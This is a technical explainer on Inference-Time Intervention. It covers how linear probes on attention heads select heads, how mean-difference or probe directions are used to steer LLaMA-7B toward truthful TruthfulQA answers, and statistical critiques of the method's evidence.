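# Inference-time steering of attention heads along linear probe directions

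## Attention heads, linear probes and activation steering

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it processes the input text to produce the next token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes some of these numbers while the model runs to change what it writes, without altering the model's weights or the prompt.

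One family of steering methods works on attention heads, which are small parallel units inside the network. A researcher collects examples of two kinds of text, such as true and false answers, and trains a simple classifier on each head's activations to find the heads where the two kinds differ most. While the model generates text, the method shifts those heads' activations from one kind towards the other. The best-known version is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which a group at Harvard published in 2023 to make models more truthful. Later researchers applied the same method to other properties, including the correctness of step-by-step reasoning.

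### A transformer layer as a sum of heads

Language models of this kind are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design. The model first turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token to which every layer adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

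Take one token, the last word of a question for instance, as it passes through layer $l$. The layer has an attention part and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary small neural network that works on each token separately. Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. It consists of $H$ heads running side by side, and each head $h$ does the following:

1. It multiplies the residual stream vector at the current token and at every earlier one by a matrix $P_l^h$. The result at each token is a much shorter vector of $D$ numbers, often 64 or 128.
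2. It scores each of those tokens for relevance to the current one and converts the scores into weights $a_j$ that add up to one.
3. It takes the weighted average of the short vectors. This average is the head output, $x_l^h = \sum_j a_j P_l^h x_{l,j}$, where $x_{l,j}$ is the residual stream at token $j$.
4. It multiplies the head output by a second matrix, the output projection $Q_l^h$, which maps the $D$ numbers back to the full width of the residual stream.

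The layer adds the results from all heads to the stream, and then the MLP makes its own addition. Writing $x_l$ for the residual stream at the current token, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the update is

$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\, x_l^h, \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l\big(x_l^{\text{mid}}\big).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

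Most descriptions of the transformer stack the attention heads' outputs into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a sum with one term for each head, because the matrix can be split into one block per head. The stacked version runs faster, but the sum makes it clear that a researcher can inspect or alter one head's contribution and leave the others alone.

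ITI reads and writes at the point between steps 3 and 4, after attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens and before the output projection. The probes take $x_l^h$ as their input there, and the method adds its shift to $x_l^h$ at the same place. Because the output projection is linear, the effect on the stream is easy to work out. Adding a vector $v$ to the head output gives

$$Q_l^h (x_l^h + v) = Q_l^h x_l^h + Q_l^h v,$$

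so the residual stream receives its usual contribution from that head plus a fixed extra vector $Q_l^h v$. The head has already computed its attention weights by then, so it still draws on the same earlier tokens in the same proportions. Later layers do receive an altered stream, and their heads may attend differently as a result. The reach of any one head is also limited. In a model with 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a shift to one head can move it within a subspace of at most 128.

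### Linear probes

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute. The researcher runs labelled examples through the frozen network, records the activations at some point in the network, and fits the classifier to predict the labels from them.

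For a single attention head the probe is

$$p_\theta(x_l^h) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\langle \theta, x_l^h \rangle\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of $D$ weights, one for each number in the head output. The inner product $\langle \theta, x_l^h \rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sigmoid maps the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Many versions add a constant $b$ to the total before applying the sigmoid, which shifts the boundary between true and false without changing its orientation. Training adjusts $\theta$ until examples labelled true get probabilities near 1 and examples labelled false get probabilities near 0, as far as the data allow.

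The weights, like the activation, are a list of $D$ numbers, so they can also be drawn as an arrow in the head's activation space. For example, if a head had only two dimensions and the probe's weights were $\theta = (2, 1)$, the activation $(1, -1)$ would have an inner product of 1 with $\theta$, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.73. The activation $(0, 1)$ has the same inner product. All points with an inner product of 1 lie on a line perpendicular to $\theta$, and the probe assigns them all the same probability. Adding $\theta/2$ to $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, -0.5)$, which raises the inner product to 3.5 and the probability to 0.97. No step of the same length in another direction would raise the probability as much.

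In more dimensions the lines become flat surfaces, and the surface where the probability equals one half is the decision boundary. The weight vector is perpendicular to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this vector the probe direction and note that researchers can treat it as the direction that represents the property. That interpretation relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode human-recognisable properties along lines or flat subspaces of their activation space.

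A probe's success is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the objections, the simplest of which is that a flexible enough classifier may learn the task by itself. One check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. If it still scores well, it is memorising. Linear probes tend to pass this check better than more complex ones, which is one reason to prefer them. Belinkov also reports experiments in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with randomised weights, so a high score should be compared with a baseline.

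Belinkov's more serious objection is that the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the model uses what the probe detects. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

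A property is decodable from an activation if a probe can predict the property from the activation, whether or not the model uses that information. An activation has a causal effect if changing it changes the model's output. Probing can show that a property is decodable, but showing a causal effect requires intervening on the activation.

### Steering and contrast sets

Steering is one such intervention. In its simplest form, the researcher picks a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, and replaces an activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ while the model generates text. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes the aim as introducing some property into the output, and lists a "loving" tone and truthfulness among the properties that researchers have tried.

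Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe perhaps the simplest example in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They record the residual stream at the input to a chosen layer while the model runs on the prompt "Love", then do the same with "Hate". They subtract the second recording from the first, multiply the difference by a coefficient, and add the result to the stream at the same layer while the model processes an unrelated prompt. In their illustration, the steered model continues "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

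A contrast set is the two groups of labelled examples from which a direction is computed. A pair of words is a very small one. For truthfulness, the natural choice is a question with one true and one false answer. For example, the set that ITI uses includes a question about whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The true answer is that "cough CPR" does not work, and the false one is that coughing can help. The researcher joins the question to each answer, runs both texts through the model and records the head outputs. Because the texts share a question, they also share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so much of the remaining difference between their outputs should have to do with truth.

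True answers to questions about popular myths often begin with a denial, so a direction computed from them may pick up denial along with truth. Using many questions tends to average out chance differences in the wording of single answers, but not a pattern of wording shared by a whole group. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) faced a similar problem with pairs of texts in which one ended in "Yes" and the other in "No". They subtracted each group's average activation from its members, which removes the constant difference between the two words.

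### Where the method came from

Researchers were steering language models through their activations some years before ITI. Turner and colleagues name the Plug and Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues as an early forerunner. It used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations towards a chosen attribute, which required repeated forward and backward passes through the network. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze a small model, GPT-2, and used gradient descent to find a vector that would make it produce a particular sentence when added to its hidden states. To change a review from negative to positive, they averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the review's vector. ITI can also use a difference between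 two class averages as its steering direction.

A second line of work looked for a representation of truth inside the model. Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that needed no labels, because people may not always be able to supply correct ones. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and searched for a linear probe that gave the statements probabilities that added up to one but were not both one half. They reasoned that few properties other than truth should behave this way, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They presented the method as a step towards finding out what a model represents as true, as distinct from what it outputs.

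*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) also supported that distinction. It compared the average quality of a model's answers with the quality of the answer the model picked as best from several. Where the second is higher, the model can recognise a better answer than it usually gives.

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) combined linear probes with activation steering of attention heads. They defined the gap between "knowing" and "telling" as the difference between how accurately a probe sorts true answers from false ones using the model's activations and how accurately the model writes answers. The definition is workable but loose. A probe that guesses is right half the time on a balanced set, while a model writing freely has no such floor, so part of any gap comes from the difference between the tasks.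 They also used ITI to test a question that Burns and colleagues had left open, whether a direction that separates true from false has any causal effect on what the model writes. ITI trains a probe on every head, keeps the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts their outputs by a fixed vector at each token the model generates. Even a positive result leaves the mechanism uncertain. In their course notes, *Steering*, Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) ask whether the selected heads compute truth or detect patterns that merely accompany truthful text.

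### TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues took both their contrast set and their main test from the benchmark introduced in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions are built around common misconceptions and span 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The benchmark targets what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they were common in its training text. For example, a model may warn that breaking a mirror brings seven years' bad luck because it learned the superstition from that text, whereas a model that gets a long multiplication wrong has learned too little from its training data. This makes the benchmark a natural place to look for models that contain more accurate information than their answers reflect, although Lin and colleagues cautioned that it would be hard to decide systematically whether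 a model "knows" an answer.

They wrote the questions with the largest version of GPT-3 in mind. They first drafted questions that some people would get wrong and removed those the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model. They acknowledge that this kind of selection can let in questions that a model gets wrong for other reasons, such as odd phrasing.

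Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers, which Li and colleagues split into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. The standard of truth is literal, so a claim that holds only within a tradition or belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" passes. A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always giving that answer, so the benchmark also grades answers for informativeness. The benchmark has a multiple-choice form as well as a free-form one. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's makers later recommended a version with one true and one false option per question, because the original lists allowed a test-taker to look for the odd one out. They also stressed that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of truthfulness.

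### Neighbouring methods

Prompting changes the model's input text, and fine-tuning changes its weights through further training. Residual-stream steering, as in the "Love" and "Hate" example, adds a vector to the whole stream at some layer, while ITI adds a separate vector to each of a few chosen heads.

Steering attention heads is similar to adding a vector to the residual stream, since every shift to a head ends up as a fixed addition to the stream. The head-level method also restricts the change to selected heads. Li and colleagues wanted to leave heads unrelated to truth unchanged, which makes the choice of heads a central part of the method.

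## Finding the attention heads with linear probes

LLaMA-7B, which Li and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. ITI changes the outputs of only the few dozen heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones.

### From TruthfulQA to a ranking of heads

The procedure starts from the 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs that Li and colleagues made from TruthfulQA, which has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. One pair labelled "true" combines the question of what happens if you step on the cracks in the pavement with the answer that nothing in particular happens.

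The model then processes every question-answer pair without generating any text. One pass per pair computes the output of every head at every token, and the researchers store the outputs at the last token. A head can use only the current token and earlier ones, so only its output at the last token can reflect the whole question and answer. This produces 1,024 datasets, one for each head, and each contains 5,918 vectors of 128 numbers. All the datasets share the same labels.

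Li and colleagues randomly split the pairs 4:1, with about 4,734 for training and 1,184 for validation. For each head, they fit a logistic regression to the training vectors and measure how many validation pairs it classifies correctly. They rank the heads by validation accuracy and keep the top K, settling on K = 48, slightly under 5% of the heads. For their main tests of steering, they repeat the selection with half of the questions and test the steered model on the other half.

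The probes are trained on activations from different text than the model processes during steering. Li and colleagues put an instruction and several sample trivia questions before each question that LLaMA-7B answered, but left these out when recording the activations. The recorded activations also come only from finished answers, whereas steering acts on a model that is partway through writing one. A head could therefore be good at classifying finished answers but have little influence on which words the model picks.

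### Results in LLaMA-7B

In every layer, many heads did no better than chance and a small share stood out. The best one, the 18th head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. Li and colleagues concluded that the model processes most of this information in its early and middle layers.

A single probe trained on the outputs of all the heads, joined into one long vector, reached 84.4% accuracy. This was only about one point better than the best single head, and with a validation set of this size the difference could easily be chance. Perhaps the heads carry much the same information, so the other 1,023 add little to the best one. But the joint probe also has 131,072 weights and fewer than 5,000 training examples, which makes it hard to use whatever else the heads contain. Compressing the vector first with principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce the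 number of inputs, made little difference, which is some evidence that the heads share information.

Li and colleagues then trained a second probe on the best head, with its direction $\theta'$ constrained to be perpendicular to the first probe's direction $\theta$. True and false pairs overlapped heavily when plotted along the two directions, but the second probe still beat chance. Li and colleagues inferred that truth occupies a subspace with several dimensions.

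A second predictive direction is weaker evidence than it seems that true and false activations differ along more than one line, because one can appear even when they differ along only one. Suppose the two classes form clouds of the same shape, stretched along the same slanted axis, and differ only in where their centres lie. The best separating direction tilts away from the line between the centres to avoid the axis along which the clouds spread out. A direction perpendicular to it will then usually pick up some of the difference between the centres. In a two-dimensional toy example in an appendix by Li and colleagues, the best direction classifies 82.5% of the points correctly and the perpendicular one 70.5%.

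### Picking the best of 1,024

The highest of 1,024 scores is likely to owe something to luck. Suppose that no head contained any information about truth, so that every probe was guessing and had a true accuracy of 50%. On $n$ validation pairs, the measured accuracies would spread around 50% with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

For 1,184 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, a little over three standard errors above the mean. The best of 1,024 useless heads would therefore score about 55%, so luck can't explain a score of 83.3%.

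Li and colleagues used much less data to tune K and the strength of the shift. They used 5% of the questions for training and another 5% for validation, or about 41 questions and 300 pairs each. With 300 pairs, the standard error is 2.9 points, and the best useless head would reach about 59% by chance. The top head would still stand out, but the lower rankings would be unreliable. A head with a true accuracy of 75% could easily score 72% or 78%. If several dozen heads have similar accuracies around the cut-off, chance largely decides which of them make the top 48.

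This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent of each other and that the heads are too, but neither is true. Answers to the same question often say much the same thing in different words, so 300 pairs contain less information than 300 unrelated examples. But heads in the same model also tend to make similar mistakes, so there are effectively fewer than 1,024 independent draws.

A researcher can measure how much the selection inflates a score by testing on data that wasn't used to make the selection. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, did this for their choice of which layer to probe, and their result changed by no more than 0.001. A ranking of heads can be checked in a similar way. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranks 144 heads by how much intervening on each one affects a copying task. The ranking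 was almost the same on held-out examples, with a rank correlation of 0.974, and the top five heads had a far larger average effect than randomly chosen ones.

The 50% baseline is also too low for ITI's data. About 56% of the pairs are false, so a probe that labelled every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. This imbalance may explain the scores of some of the weaker heads.

Li and colleagues describe a random split of the pairs and don't mention keeping the answers to one question together. With about seven answers per question, a random 4:1 split puts at least one other answer to the same question in the training set for nearly every validation pair. A probe could then classify an answer correctly because it resembles a training answer to that question, without learning anything general about truth. This would affect the ranking of heads and the 83.3% accuracy. It would not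 leak test questions into the steering results, because Li and colleagues held out whole questions for those.

Even a careful split does not remove the differences in style between true and false answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on six surface features of an answer, including its length, amount of hedging and number of negations. They did not give the classifier the question, and they kept both answers to a question on the same side of each split. The classifier still correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

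These figures come from the newer two-option version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions, so they don't transfer exactly to ITI's 5,918 pairs. They suggest that 69% is a more realistic baseline than 50% for the best head, although Namjoo and colleagues caution that denying a myth is often the right answer.

### The 40-point gap

Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between "knowing" (probe accuracy) and "telling" (generation accuracy) for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. However, the separate figures they give differ by about 52 points. The probe on the best head is 83.3% accurate, while 31.6% of the unmodified model's answers are truthful.

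Neither difference measures hidden knowledge, because classifying finished answers is a very different task from writing new ones. A probe that always chose "false" would score 56%. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same benchmark. When Li and colleagues put some of the benchmark's questions and answers in the model's prompt, its share of truthful answers rose to 49.5% without steering.

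The difference in format probably doesn't account for the whole gap. LLaMA-7B also did badly when it only had to rank fixed answers, giving the highest probability to the true option on 25.7% of questions. If a classifier judges 83% of single answers correctly and its errors are independent, it should pick the one true answer out of five about three quarters of the time. But the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the model represents the sentence as true, so this comparison is also imperfect.

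Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a fairer test. They point out that recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one, so they measure how well a model ranks many candidate answers to the same question. For each of about 1,700 factual questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every candidate in two ways. The external scores use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when a prompt asks whether the candidate is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden state. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$, the measure of knowledge is

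$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$. The measure is simply the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

The probe outperformed every external score for all three models and all four types of question. Its average advantage was 40% in relative terms, so it is not directly comparable to the 40% in the ITI paper. The advantage ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A gap therefore remains when the probe and the external scores are tested on the same task, though it was modest for Llama. The gap is also hard to exploit, since choosing the sample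 the probe ranked highest out of the 1,000 raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) made a similar comparison for multiple-choice questions in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The hidden states contained both kinds of information, which often pointed to different options.

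Villuri and colleagues looked for the point at which such information gets lost. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" also had an AUROC of 0.887. The score for "YES" was always higher, but the margin was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold by one fitted constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

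This result shows that a probe can far outperform a model's answers even when most of the information is available in the model's output scores. The problems were synthetic logic problems, so the result can't show how much of LLaMA-7B's gap on TruthfulQA has the same cause. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote out their conclusions in full, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on hidden states.

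### Why ITI leaves most heads alone

If one probe on all the heads is as accurate as the best single-head probe, ITI could shift all the heads at once. Li and colleagues compared this option with two others. Point-wise selection ranks the individual coordinates of the head outputs by the size of their weights in the joint probe and shifts only the highest-ranked ones. The third option shifts the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. These last two methods change the same number of coordinates, 48 × 128 = 6,144, and each of the three methods uses the strength that worked best for it.

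The main score, true\*informative, is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities from their original values.

| What ITI shifts | True\*informative (%) | Truthful (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| All heads | 35.4 | 37.1 | 0.08 |
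| Selected coordinates | 39.2 | 55.3 | 1.95 |
| Selected heads | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

Selecting single coordinates produced the most truthful answers, but dividing the first column by the second implies that only about 71% of those answers were informative, compared with 94% when Li and colleagues selected whole heads. The KL divergence was also about seven times as large. Shifting every head did little harm or good, and it worked best at a quarter of the strength that was best for selected heads.

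Li and colleagues conclude that it is important to steer only a few places, and that whole heads are a good unit for choosing them. The evidence is fairly thin. Over five runs, the true\*informative score with selected heads had a standard deviation of about 5 points, larger than its 3.1-point lead over selected coordinates. Its 6.9-point lead over shifting every head is somewhat more convincing. The much smaller disturbance to the model's predictions is a better argument for whole heads than the difference in the main score.

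Ranking heads by probe accuracy also requires a task hard enough that their accuracies differ. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the behaviour of language models, includes tasks on which hundreds of heads tie for the top score, so the 48 heads to steer are chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. On the fixed-ending task, probes on 650 heads classified every validation example correctly, yet ITI had a success rate of 0.0%. The suggested explanation is that simple cues separated the two groups of examples, and many heads detected the cues without controlling the behaviour. One remedy is to choose heads by their effect on the model's output instead.

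### Non-linear probes and longer stretches of text

A linear probe on the last token may overlook heads that represent truth nonlinearly or at earlier tokens. In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (NL-ITI, 2024), Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues therefore replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network with one hidden layer, and trained it on each head's average output over the last few tokens of the answer. They used a similar average to compute the vector for the shift. The best combination was four tokens for the probe and six for the shift.

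Hoscilowicz and colleagues tested the changes on LLaMA-2-7B with the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The model gave the true option the highest probability on 33.5% of questions without steering, 36.4% with ITI and 50.2% with NL-ITI. The score fell to 43.0% without the new probe and to 40.8% without the averaging over tokens, so both changes helped. The new probe affects only which heads the method selects, which suggests that ITI's linear ranking had missed some useful heads. They chose the numbers of tokens by comparing TruthfulQA scores across a grid of settings, so 50.2% is the best of many results and probably somewhat too high.

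Probe networks larger than the one with a single hidden layer did worse, probably because they overfitted. The small network improved most on logistic regression in the language model's first six layers, and its accuracy varied less from head to head. Hoscilowicz and colleagues concluded that information about truth is spread across many more heads than linear probes suggest. The small network may instead have gained accuracy by combining simple features of the text that the head never combines.

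*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes a similar pattern for calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It uses non-linear probes on 960 heads and adds up how much of the variation each one explains. The top 48 heads, 5% of them, accounted for 15.8% of the total, about three times their proportional share, but it took 526 heads to reach 80%. Adding up the scores counts the same information repeatedly if several heads carry it, so the information may be less spread out than these figures suggest.

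### What the selected heads do on other text

All of these rankings come from one narrow kind of text, and a head that separates true from false answers to trivia questions may do something different on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool at Anthropic for examining what a head does across a broad sample of text, and found that a head's behaviour on all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

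Earlier work on how Claude Haiku 3.5 breaks lines had already identified one head that helps compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. In other text, the same head connects the tokens that make up a long word, or a year such as 1776, which is split into "1" and "776". The three behaviours appear to be unrelated.

Another head was known for picking out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the passages on which it was most active. Its broader role seems to be finding whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, such as an answer, a label in a classification task or something from a dialogue.

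Luger and colleagues studied only a few heads, and not the ones ITI selects. But if ITI's 48 heads are like the ones they studied, some will have other functions, and ITI shifts them at every token the model generates, even when the truth of an answer isn't at issue. The probes can't detect those functions because they are trained only to distinguish true answers from false ones.

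## Choosing the direction and applying the shift

ITI adds a vector to the output of each of the 48 heads it selects. The probes used to select the heads provide one candidate for this vector, but another vector worked better.

### Four candidate directions

Li and colleagues compared four directions. The probe direction is the weight vector $\theta$ of the head's own probe. To see what a step along it does, take the probability $p_\theta(x)$ that the probe assigns to "true" and differentiate its logarithm with respect to the head output $x$:

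$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) = \big(1 - p_\theta(x)\big)\,\theta.$$

The factor in front of $\theta$ is always positive, so the gradient points along $\theta$ wherever the activation starts. Adding a positive multiple of $\theta$ is therefore one step of gradient ascent on the probe's output. The step changes the activation and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. ITI drops the factor $1 - p_\theta(x)$, so the shift doesn't shrink when the probe's output is already close to 1. The shift necessarily raises the probe's output, whether or not any later layer uses the head's activation in the same way as the probe.

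The mean-difference direction makes no use of the probe's weights. The researcher averages the head's outputs over the true answers, does the same for the false ones, and subtracts:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The third candidate comes from contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. Li and colleagues gave it one true and one false answer to each question without marking which was which. A direction found this way is as likely to point towards false as towards true, so they used the labels afterwards to decide which way to push. They also tried random directions, to see what disturbing the heads does by itself.

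They searched for the best strength $\alpha$ for each direction separately. The unit of $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the direction in question. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, they found:

| Direction | Best α | True\*informative (%) | Truthful (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
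| Probe direction | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

Random directions changed almost nothing, even at 20 standard deviations. Shifting along the probe direction gained 4.3 points, and shifting along the difference between the class means gained 11.8. Li and colleagues used the mean difference in their other experiments unless they noted otherwise. The best version of ITI therefore uses the probes only to choose the heads and takes the direction from the class means, so descriptions of ITI as steering along probe directions fit only the weaker version.

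The mean difference scored 7.5 points higher than the probe direction, a fairly large lead at about one and a half times the standard deviation of its score over five runs. It also disturbed the model more, with a KL divergence over four times as high, so the table doesn't show which direction would score higher if both disturbed the model equally. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

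### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

The direction that best separates two classes can tilt away from the line between their averages, as in the earlier example of two slanted clouds. It can then be a poor direction to push along, and an example with numbers shows why.

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers. On average, the first is 1 higher for true answers than for false ones, and the second is the same for both, so $\delta = (1, 0)$. Within each class, each number has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because something unrelated to truth, perhaps answer length, moves them up and down together.

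A classifier can exploit the correlation. If the second number is unusually high, the first is probably high for the same unrelated reason, so subtracting most of the second from the first removes much of the noise. For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, as Marks and Tegmark prove in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Here that gives

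$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

This direction is about 42 degrees from the mean difference. It classifies answers much better, sorting 87% correctly, compared with 69% for the first number alone. A step of length 1 along it raises the first number by 0.74 but also lowers the second by 0.67, although true and false answers don't differ in the second number. If later layers use only the first number as a sign of truth, much of the shift is wasted, and whatever the second number represents changes unnecessarily.

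The length of the step also changes. The classifier selects a direction with little noise, so the standard deviation within each class is only $\sqrt{0.19/1.81} \approx 0.32$ along the probe direction, compared with 1 along the mean difference. The same $\alpha$ then moves the activation about a third as far. (If the standard deviation covers both classes together, as in ITI, the figures are 0.49 and 1.12, and the step is a little under half as long.) But short steps can't fully explain the table above, because Li and colleagues could lengthen the step along the probe direction by raising $\alpha$, and they still found that 15 worked best.

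*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described the same problem in brain recordings a decade earlier. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Anyone who read these weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both sensors. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

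They call the weights a filter, and contrast it with a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. For a single signal, the filter $w$ and the pattern $a$ are related by

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-number example, this formula turns the probe direction $(1, -0.9)$ back into $(1, 0)$, the mean difference. So a probe direction is a filter, suited to reading a property from an activation, and the mean difference is the matching pattern, which describes how the activation differs when the property is present. Steering tries to reproduce that difference, which is a reason to prefer the pattern. A pattern is still only a correlation, though. Nothing in the formula refers to the layers that come after the head.

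### Arguments for the mean difference

The best direction depends on how later layers use the head's output, which the researcher usually doesn't know. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a proof for this case. Suppose the model computes its own measure of truth from an activation $x$ as $\beta \cdot x$ plus a constant. Adding a vector of length $a$ in the direction $u$ changes the result by $a\,\beta \cdot u$. If the researcher knew $\beta$, the best $u$ would point along $\beta$.

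The proof treats $\beta$ as unknown and assumes only that the model's reading predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Any such $\beta$ must have a positive inner product with $\delta$, since otherwise the false examples would score at least as high on average as the true ones. A shift along $\delta$ therefore always raises the score. Every other direction has a component perpendicular to $\delta$, and for some permitted $\beta$ that component lowers the score by more than the rest of the shift raises it.

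In the two-number example, a model that read the head along $\beta = (1, 2)$ would still beat chance. A shift of length 1 along the mean difference raises this reading by 1, but the same shift along the probe direction lowers it by about 0.6. If the model instead read the head along $(1, -0.9)$, exactly as the probe does, the shift along the probe direction would raise the reading by about 1.35, compared with 1 for the mean difference. The proof guarantees that a shift along the mean difference has the right sign even in the worst case, but not that it has a useful size, and a trained model may be far from the worst case.

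Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a simpler argument for shifting by the mean difference. They pair each unwanted example's activation $h_-$ with a wanted one, $h_+$, and find the single vector $v$ that minimises the average of $\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$. That vector is the mean of the differences, because the mean minimises squared error. The argument is correct, but it concerns only where the activations end up, so we can't conclude from it that the shifted model will write better answers.

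Their analysis also helps explain why the two directions are sometimes almost the same. If a classifier starts with all its weights at zero, the first training step goes roughly along the mean difference, and later steps turn away from it. A probe whose training stops early or strongly penalizes large weights stays closer to the mean difference.

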